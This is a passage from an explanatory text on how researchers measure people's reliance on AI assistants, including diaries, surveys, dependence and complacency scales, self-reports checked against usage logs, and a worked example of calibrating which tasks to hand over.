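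Prompts sent at random times are more likely to catch long tasks than short ones, so the results need a correction. Suppose Ruth writes five letters alone at 25 minutes each and hands over five at 5 minutes each. She hands over 50% of her letters, but they take up only 25 of the 150 minutes she spends on letters. On average, about 17% of the prompts that reach her during a letter will arrive while she is using the assistant. The more time the assistant saves, the more this uncorrected share understates its use. Researchers can correct it by asking how long each task took and weighting each response in inverse proportion to that time.

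A diary can in principle record every task, but people forget small ones, and the tasks they hand to a system in ten seconds are probably the easiest to forget. Keeping a diary may also change the behaviour it records. A participant who is asked every evening whether she could have used the assistant may start thinking of it in restaurants, where it would not have occurred to her before.

A short diary also gives an imprecise estimate for one person. If Ruth records twenty bills and hands over eight, her underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 60%. She would have to keep the diary for months to show that her rate was above a benchmark of 20%. Linking the diary to the assistant's log, with her permission, would at least reduce memory errors. The log would give an accurate count of the bills she handed over, and she would need to write down only the ones she did herself.

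## Surveys that ask people how much they rely on a system

Asking people how much they rely on a system is much quicker than having them keep a diary for months, which few would do. They give answers such as "I use the assistant 70% of the time", but researchers ask about reliance in several ways, and the answers don't all mean the same thing.

### What the questions are about

Suppose Ruth fills in a questionnaire about splitting bills. She answers that she hands 40% of them to an assistant, would want it to do "a lot" of the work, is unlikely to act on its answer without checking, trusts its arithmetic completely, and doesn't feel dependent on it. These answers are consistent, because she would hand over more bills if typing were quicker, and she checks because the assistant sometimes misreads a receipt, not because it adds up badly.

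Some surveys ask people to estimate how much of their work they do with a system, which is a question about their behavior. Anthropic, for example, asked its staff to estimate the percentage of their daily work in which they used Claude. Researchers can use such estimates to learn roughly how often people rely on a system, provided respondents remember well and count the same things as the researcher.

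Some surveys ask people what they expect to do next. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries solved three problems about factory data, using either a chat assistant or a dashboard of charts. After each problem, they rated from 1 ("unlikely") to 7 ("likely") whether they would act or decide "based solely on the information" they had just obtained. Two more items asked about acting after a colleague's second opinion and after a check with other tools. Asking these questions separately is useful because someone who would never act on the assistant's answer alone might still consult it about everything.

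Their intentions did not differ reliably between the assistant and the dashboard. Their decisions were about equally good, earning 76% of the available marks with the assistant and 73% with the dashboard. But the marks fell from 89% on the easiest problem to 49% on the hardest. A manager who answered 7 after the hardest problem would be planning to act on a tool with which people typically earned about half the marks. The manager's behavior may not match that intention, since someone may intend to check and then run out of time.

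Trust ratings can change even when a system's reliability stays the same. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One asked for confirmation before recording a dose, one recorded it automatically with an undo button, and one did everything itself. The 27 people with complete ratings scored these versions 3.86, 4.00 and 3.72 out of 5 for trust and reliance, and the difference between the last two was statistically significant. All three versions recognised medicines in the same way, so people were responding to how much control they had.

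One of the statements participants rated was "I knew when I should rely on the system and when I should not." Agreement is weak evidence of good calibration, because people who rely on a system at the wrong moments usually don't realise it and may agree as readily as people who choose well. The study by You and Zhou did not test whether the system was correct, so it could not show whether participants' confidence was justified. Trust ratings are not a reliable measure of use either, since the aviators' ratings did not predict how long they kept their automation on.

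### How much people want to hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had all used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

Each scenario described a task in one sentence, with a picture. Participants imagined an AI that could do the whole task and chose how much of it they would want the AI to do. The options were "none", "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "the entire amount". This is a proportional reliance rating, a person's own statement of how a task is, or should be, divided between themselves and a system. Participants here answered in words rather than percentages, and said how the task should be divided.

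Participants chose "none" in 16.0% of ratings, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and "the entire amount" in 15.0%. They wanted at least a moderate amount of automation in about two-thirds of ratings, but seldom wanted to hand over the whole task. The table shows the average for each area, counting "none" as 0 and "the entire amount" as 4.

| Area | One of its five scenarios | Average rating |
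|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Translating documents or conversations | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes for the ingredients at home | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
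| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

People were most reluctant about mental health, where 31.8% of ratings were "none". In communication, 25.3% were "the entire amount". Personal finance has an average near the middle of the table, but people disagreed about it, with 18.7% of ratings at "none" and 17.0% at "the entire amount". Differences between individual tasks are harder to establish because each scenario received only about 58 ratings.

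Wheeler and colleagues also estimated which of a person's other answers were associated with wanting more automation, controlling for the remaining answers, the area, the scenario and the person's background.

| Answer | Change in the 0–4 rating |
|---|---|
| Trusts the AI agent with the task, per point on a five-point scale | +0.47 |
| Wants the AI to lead if it works in a team with a human, per point | +0.20 |
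| Has used AI for this task before, compared with not having done so | +0.16 |
| Expects to save money, per point | +0.07 |
| Worries that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |

Trust was the strongest of these predictors. Someone who trusted the agent "a lot" would rate a task about 0.95 points higher than someone who trusted it "a little", which is slightly more than the gap between travel and mental health. Privacy concerns, income and general attitude to AI made no clear difference once the model included the other answers.

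These links may be weaker than they look. Each person rated their trust and the share of the work they wanted the AI to do within a few minutes, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers would make the two ratings correlate. Wanting the AI to lead is also close to wanting it to do more, so it would be surprising if those answers were unrelated.

Participants also stated what they would pay for an automated version of each task. They wanted the most automation in travel, but their median offer was only $5 for a one-off service, compared with $15 for work tasks, where they wanted less automation. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that handing over the task is worth a lot to the person. Some survey answers can also be careless, such as one person's offer of $200,000.

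People who give the same rating can have different arrangements in mind. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted any automation to describe how the AI should do the task, and sorted 2,156 usable answers. About 66% asked for help or advice, 48% asked the AI to do the task or part of it, and 26% asked for both. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a review, an approval or the final decision for a person, although Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people often wanted to keep the final say. The question did not ask about this, so other respondents may have taken it for granted.

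### Why a wish can't show miscalibration

Respondents were asked to suppose that the AI could do the task completely. A rating of "a lot" therefore reflects a wish about an imagined agent and is weak evidence of how the person uses the assistant they have. These stated wishes may also change once people encounter real errors, as Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge.

Even if everyone acted on their wishes, we couldn't tell from their ratings who would be relying too much. The same rating can be too high for one person and right for another, just as Ruth and Tom used reminders identically, but it was too much for one of them and right for the other.

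Wheeler and colleagues collected some of the information a benchmark requires. People who wanted little or no automation could give reasons such as the seriousness of a mistake or their enjoyment of the task, which correspond to the stakes and the lost enjoyment. Participants did not demonstrate how well they did the task themselves. They rated their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of the two, but not their confidence in their own ability, which Lee and Moray had found to matter as much as trust in the machine.

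The sample also limits how far the results apply. About 88% of participants called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and 54% used a chat assistant daily or more often. People with less experience may want something different.

### Complacency

In automation research, complacency means checking a system less often than one should. Some questionnaires are meant to identify people prone to it before anything goes wrong. An early scale from 1993 mainly measured trust in particular technologies, and it soon became dated because some of its items mentioned video recorders and library card catalogues.

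For a newer scale, 475 people recruited online rated their agreement with ten general statements that did not mention particular devices. The statements fell into two groups, one about handing work to automation when life is busy and the other about whether watching automation is a waste of time. Agreement with the first group barely predicted agreement with the second (correlation 0.14).

The developers also asked people how often they would check automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car with a lot to do. People who thought watching automation was a waste of time said they would check less (a correlation of −0.38). Willingness to hand over work when busy was almost unrelated to checking (−0.07). Handing over a task and checking it afterwards therefore seem to be separate habits, and a statement such as "I use the assistant 70% of the time" describes only how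 often someone hands tasks over.

The imagined checking is also self-reported, so the result links one set of answers to another. A better test would compare the scale with checks that researchers can count, like the presses of the space bar in the harvester experiment. A low rate of checking isn't always a sign of complacency, and for most of the harvester drivers it was sensible.

### Feeling dependent

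Scales of dependence on AI have questions about feelings and self-control, and often draw on addiction research. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared several of these scales with how dependent people considered themselves. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 290 US adults aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Participants explained in their own words what dependence on a chatbot means and rated how dependent they felt. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, and the other 216 were neutral or disagreed.

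| Statement | Scale | Median, dependent | Median, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feels uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Becomes fully absorbed when using them | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always needs them to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Is emotionally dependent on them | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |

People who called themselves dependent scored higher on most of these items, but their overall scores on every dependence scale were still on the "disagree" side. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match what young people mean by dependence. That seems right for the items about emotional attachment, since only five of the 74 said they used chatbots for companionship.

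At least half of the people who felt dependent on AI chatbots disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Another possible explanation is that they thought their dependence was reasonable, like a short-sighted person's dependence on glasses. Unlike "dependent", "too much" implies a comparison with some benchmark. Participants also applied their own definitions of dependence, so two people who agreed equally strongly might have meant different things.

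Participants' descriptions are more informative than the scores. They associated dependence with constant use, with using chatbots to save time, and with handing learning, decisions and emotional support over to them. One participant had depended on AI completely to pass a mathematics class. A programmer who now mostly reviewed code had noticed their coding skills fading. These accounts are about lost practice, although Milton and colleagues didn't test anyone's skills.

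People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length didn't distinguish the two groups. Feeling dependent can be a sign of frequent use, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, or worry about losing a skill, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot is right or whether the person would do better alone.

### What workers estimate

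Employers and AI companies often ask workers for a percentage. Anthropic asked its staff what share of their work involves Claude and what share they "could fully delegate" to it. The answer options were twenty-point bands that overlapped at the edges, so someone whose answer was exactly 20% could tick either of two. If the company calculated the reported average of 59% from the middle of each band, the true average of people's estimates could be anywhere from 49% to 69%.

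Also, the first question measures what people do, while the second, because of the word "could", measures what they think Claude is capable of. An engineer who could hand over half her work but prefers to do it herself would give the same answer to the second question as one who already hands over half.

A much larger survey, launched by Anthropic in April 2026, also asked about capability. Claude users were asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, with five options from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic analysed about 9,700 replies. Nearly six in ten chose a higher option for the following year than for the present.

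The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% of users currently say AI can do 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% say 60% to 90%, and about 4% chose the highest band. The total of 51% includes everyone who chose 30% or more. If the people in the 30–60% band were spread evenly across it, only about 29% of users thought AI could do at least half their work. The article also describes the highest band as people's "entire job", but the survey option was "nearly all".

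Even an accurate version of the headline would describe how capable people think AI is, not how much they rely on it, though the first may affect the second. Early-career workers gave the highest estimates, perhaps because they have more routine tasks than their senior colleagues or because they are less able to spot AI's mistakes. We can't tell which from the estimates alone.

The respondents were also unrepresentative of the US workforce. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied, so the results don't cover those who tried Claude but hardly used it.

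### Self-reports against logs

Researchers can test self-reports about phones and social media by comparing them with records from the devices. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues combined many such comparisons and found a correlation of about 0.38 between reported and logged use, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the logs. For questionnaires about problematic use, which resemble the AI dependence scales, the correlation was about 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

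The same figures may not apply to AI assistants, but a reliance share is probably harder to report than hours on a phone, because people have to remember the times they didn't use the system as well as the times they did. Ruth may remember photographing a long receipt last week, but she has less reason to remember halving a bill for two.

Recall is harder still over longer periods. In August 2025, Anthropic asked its staff to estimate what share of their work they used Claude for, both then and a year earlier. The averages were 59% and 28%, so use appeared to have more than doubled. If the true share a year earlier had been 40%, use would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.1.

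Survey questions with vague denominators cause errors even when people remember everything. Ruth handed over five of her ten letters, but those took up only 17% of her letter-writing time. If a researcher asks how much of her letter-writing she hands over, without specifying letters or time, both 50% and 17% are correct, and the survey responses will mix the two measures.

People may also give the answer they think will please whoever is asking. Anthropic surveyed its own employees about Claude, which it makes, and the survey was not anonymous, so they may have exaggerated how useful Claude was, as the company acknowledges. A student answering a lecturer's questionnaire about essays, by contrast, has a reason to understate how much AI wrote.

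Who replies also biases the results. Anthropic received 68 of its 132 replies through posts in company channels and the other 64 after messaging 207 people directly. Enthusiasts and critics were probably more likely to reply than people with no strong opinion.

Anthropic compared the survey with about 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This agrees with people's impression that they were delegating more. Like other logs, though, the transcripts leave out work done by hand, so they can't confirm the survey's 59% figure.

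Some of the agreement between the two sources is a coincidence. In the survey, 37% of staff said they used Claude every day to build new features, and 36.9% of the August transcripts involved building new features. The first is a share of people and the second is a share of transcripts, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Anthropic also mentions a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work, so people can evidently misjudge the effects of using AI as well as how much they use it.

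Anthropic's 2026 survey linked each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their Claude sessions. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks in the coming year, so the answers have some connection with behaviour. If the survey asked about reliance, the same method could test whether people who say they hand over most of their writing do so in those sessions.

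### The right overall figure with the wrong habits

Suppose Ruth's memory is perfect and her figure is exactly right. She is on holiday in Spain, and at each meal she has two kinds of question to answer, equally often: what a dish on the menu is, and whether her friend Tom will like it. The assistant translates 95% of the dishes correctly, while Ruth gets 60% right. Ruth predicts whether Tom will like a dish correctly 95% of the time because she knows him, while the assistant is right 60% of the time.

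She hands over half of the questions of each kind, with no idea which ones she or the assistant will get wrong. When a researcher asks how much she relies on the assistant, she answers 50%. That is also the ideal overall share, because she should hand over every translation and none of the questions about Tom. By the accuracy formula used for the recycling, she gets 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5% of the translations right, and the same share of the questions about Tom. She could have got 95% right overall.

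| Translations handed over | Questions about Tom handed over | Overall rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 86.25% |

A person who rates their overall reliance at 50% could be getting the best possible result, the worst, or anything in between. Someone who reports 75% is further from the ideal overall share than Ruth, but would do better than her if they handed over all the translations. If the researcher advised that person to cut back to 50% without saying on which tasks, they might start translating menus themselves and do worse.

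Asking for a separate rating for each task would help. Ruth would report 50% for translation and 50% for Tom's tastes. But the researcher couldn't tell that these ratings showed a problem without knowing that her benchmarks were 100% and 0%, which depend on how accurate she and the assistant are at each task.

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, proposed an experiment to measure people's trust, their behaviour, and how well they and the system each perform. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt in a game and can pass any share of the work to a robot called Otto. In a first round without Otto, the game adjusts the speed of the belt until the player can sort 80% of the shapes. Otto then successfully sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes it receives, depending on the round. The game pauses after every 20 shapes so that players can rate their trust in Otto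 and in themselves.

Goroza and colleagues plan to compare the share of shapes that players hand over with Otto's capability, but a match between the two is not necessarily ideal. Suppose a player can sort 80 of every 100 shapes perfectly and misses the rest only because the belt is too fast. If Otto sorts 50% of its shapes correctly, the player should hand over only the 20 they would miss, for a total of 80 + 10 = 90. Handing over 50 to match Otto's 50% would give 50 + 25 = 75, which is worse than the 80 they would sort without Otto.

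A survey could collect similar information on a small scale. The researcher could ask Ruth to rate the two tasks separately, have her translate ten dishes without help, and give the same ten to the assistant. If her true accuracy is 60%, she will get between four and eight right about nine times in ten. Ten dishes are enough to reveal a large difference from the assistant's 95%, but too few to reliably detect a difference of five or ten points. To test her on Tom's tastes, the researcher would have to wait until he had tried the food.

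The researcher also needs to ask how serious a mistake would be. Ruth relies on the assistant too little for translations and too much for questions about Tom's tastes. She makes 17.5 more mistakes per 100 translations than if she gave them all to the assistant, and 17.5 more per 100 questions about Tom than if she answered them all herself. If Tom dislikes a dish, he can swap plates with her, but if he is allergic to nuts and she mistranslates *almendras*, the Spanish for almonds, he could end up in hospital. Her translation habit is therefore the one to change first.
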